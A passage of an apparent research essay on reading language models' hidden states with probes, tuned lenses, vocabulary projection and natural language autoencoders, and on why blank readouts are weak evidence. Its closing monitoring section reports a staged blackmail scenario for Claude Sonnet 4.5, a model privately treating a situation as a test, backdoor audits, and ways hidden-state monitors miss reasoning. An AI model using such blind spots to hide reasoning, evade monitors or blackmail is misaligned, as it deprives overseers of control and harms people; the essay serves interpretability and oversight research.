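As a second check, the researchers used a tuned lens and searched far more widely. They counted Justin Bieber as present if the first token of his name ranked in the top 100 at any layer and at either position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so there are 64 opportunities for a hit. If ranks were random across its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false hit would be only about 5%. But if the top 100 were drawn at random from some 2,000 tokens that begin names, the chance would be 5% at each opportunity and 96% across all 64, assuming they are independent.

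The researchers compared their probes with a majority-class baseline, but did not report how often the tuned-lens rule would count unrelated people as hits. The probe and the tuned lens agreed on 86–92% of questions, but the researchers note that most of this agreement comes from questions where neither method found the entity. The probe was positive for only 11–21% of questions, so a method that never found anything would agree with it on 79–89%. The agreement does imply that the tuned lens found the entity in fewer than half of the questions, which rules out the worst case, but it is still unknown how many of those hits occurred by chance.

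Failed readouts matter more than successful ones for the study's main conclusion. In 32% to 54% of questions, depending on the model, the written reasoning named an intermediate entity, right or wrong, that the probe did not detect. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reached its answer through a shortcut. But the model could also have held the entity in a form the probe missed, retrieved it one token later, or read it from its own written reasoning.

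Their patching experiment is inconclusive. They replaced the state at the probed layer with one from a random question and counted any change in the output. Among questions where further training improved the agreement between written and internal reasoning, the patch changed the output in 61% of cases before that training and 65% after it. In Qwen3-8B, the most common improvement was among questions where the probe had found nothing, so the high rate makes it less likely that the state was irrelevant. But the patch also replaced everything else in the state, including information about the subject. Counting only the cases where the output changed to the answer expected from the new entity would give a clearer result.

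This uncertainty matters in practice because the study uses the probe's output to train the models. The main change in Qwen3-8B on two-hop questions, seen in 21% of cases, was that it stopped naming intermediate entities the probe had not detected. If the model was using some of those entities in a form the probe did not detect, the training taught it to omit steps it actually used from its written reasoning.

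### What to report about training data

The meaning of a failed readout depends on how often the method finds a result that the model does use. Suppose a model uses b in half of its answers, and the readout wrongly shows b in 2% of the others. If the readout detects 99% of the cases where the model uses b, then after a blank readout the probability that the model used b is

0.01/(0.01 + 0.98) ≈ 0.01

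If the readout detects only 5% of the intermediate results that a model computes, the probability that the model computed a result despite a blank readout is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.98), or about 0.49. The blank readout is then almost no evidence about whether the model computed the result.

Training data can move a model from one of these situations to the other. When small transformers learned from partial computations, b eventually ranked first in over 99% of the states that supplied the second lookup. When they learned only from complete examples, b's token was almost never near the top. A detection rate measured on models trained with partial computations, or atomic facts, therefore does not apply to models trained without them. A paper that reports a readout should answer these questions about training:

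- Did single steps appear as examples, and for how many of the possible intermediate results?
- Did those examples begin with the same tokens as the full task, so that the same hidden state had to produce b as an output?
- Did any loss apply directly to hidden states, and at which layers?
- Did the model learn from written solutions that name b?

The description should also include whether both steps use the same function and whether the model ties its input and output embeddings, because either design choice could make b readable for other reasons.

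For most pretrained models, researchers cannot answer these questions. They can report this limitation and measure the detection rate directly on test questions where patching has shown that the model uses b. Where the training text is public, they can also count how often each fact appears in it.

### Vocabulary projection as a first look

There are good reasons to keep using vocabulary projection despite these limits. It needs no labels or training, and a single run of the model gives a readout for every layer and position. It can also reveal something researchers weren't looking for, whereas a probe can detect only the values in its labels. Ostrow and colleagues list several discoveries that came from decoding intermediate layers, either directly or with a learned map. One is that when a prompt contains worked examples with false answers, the model's predictions go wrong only after a critical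 layer. Another is that a single hidden state can carry information about tokens several positions ahead.

Lincroft and colleagues tried the technique with thirteen philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in prompts they wrote themselves. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers.

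If nearly every beginner finds an interesting readout within one session, a striking token in a single prompt is weak evidence of how the model works. One student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from such readouts, and others said they wanted a way to intervene.

A sensible compromise is to use vocabulary projection to form hypotheses, then test them on new prompts, starting with patching. An unexpected token is a reason to investigate. Researchers should also keep investigating after a blank readout, because otherwise they would never examine the unreadable states that the model uses.

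### Monitoring models through their hidden states

Developers increasingly want to read hidden states because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal states.

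A successful readout can identify something that affects a model's behaviour. In a staged scenario designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When Anthropic suppressed these and related components, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it never does otherwise in this scenario.

Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead of single tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a hidden state into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what a hidden state encodes, so the researchers cannot check a description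 directly. They reward accurate reconstruction instead.

Such a tool always produces some text, so its failures are harder to notice than a blank readout. If information about John Lennon makes up only a small part of the hidden state, a description that omits him could still allow a good reconstruction. The tool might also name Lennon when the state contains only the song title and the relation, because the describing model starts as a copy of the original and could work out the performer itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

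A blank readout from any of these tools is not by itself evidence that the model did no reasoning. The model may have used a code the tool cannot decode or reasoned at a position the monitor does not cover. The behaviour may also have been inactive. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, notes that earlier audits with the Jacobian lens read hidden states on prompts that elicit the behaviour. Someone monitoring a model for an unknown backdoor does not have such prompts.

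The strongest evidence for giving blank readouts some weight comes from an experiment in which Anthropic removed the most active readable components throughout the text. Claude's multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, although it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its reasoning on those tests therefore depended heavily on components that the Jacobian lens can read. But the experiment does not show how often the lens misses a step, or whether the result would hold for a model trained differently. Researchers could estimate the miss rate by giving each model problems with known intermediate results, confirming by patching that the model uses them, and counting how many the lens misses.
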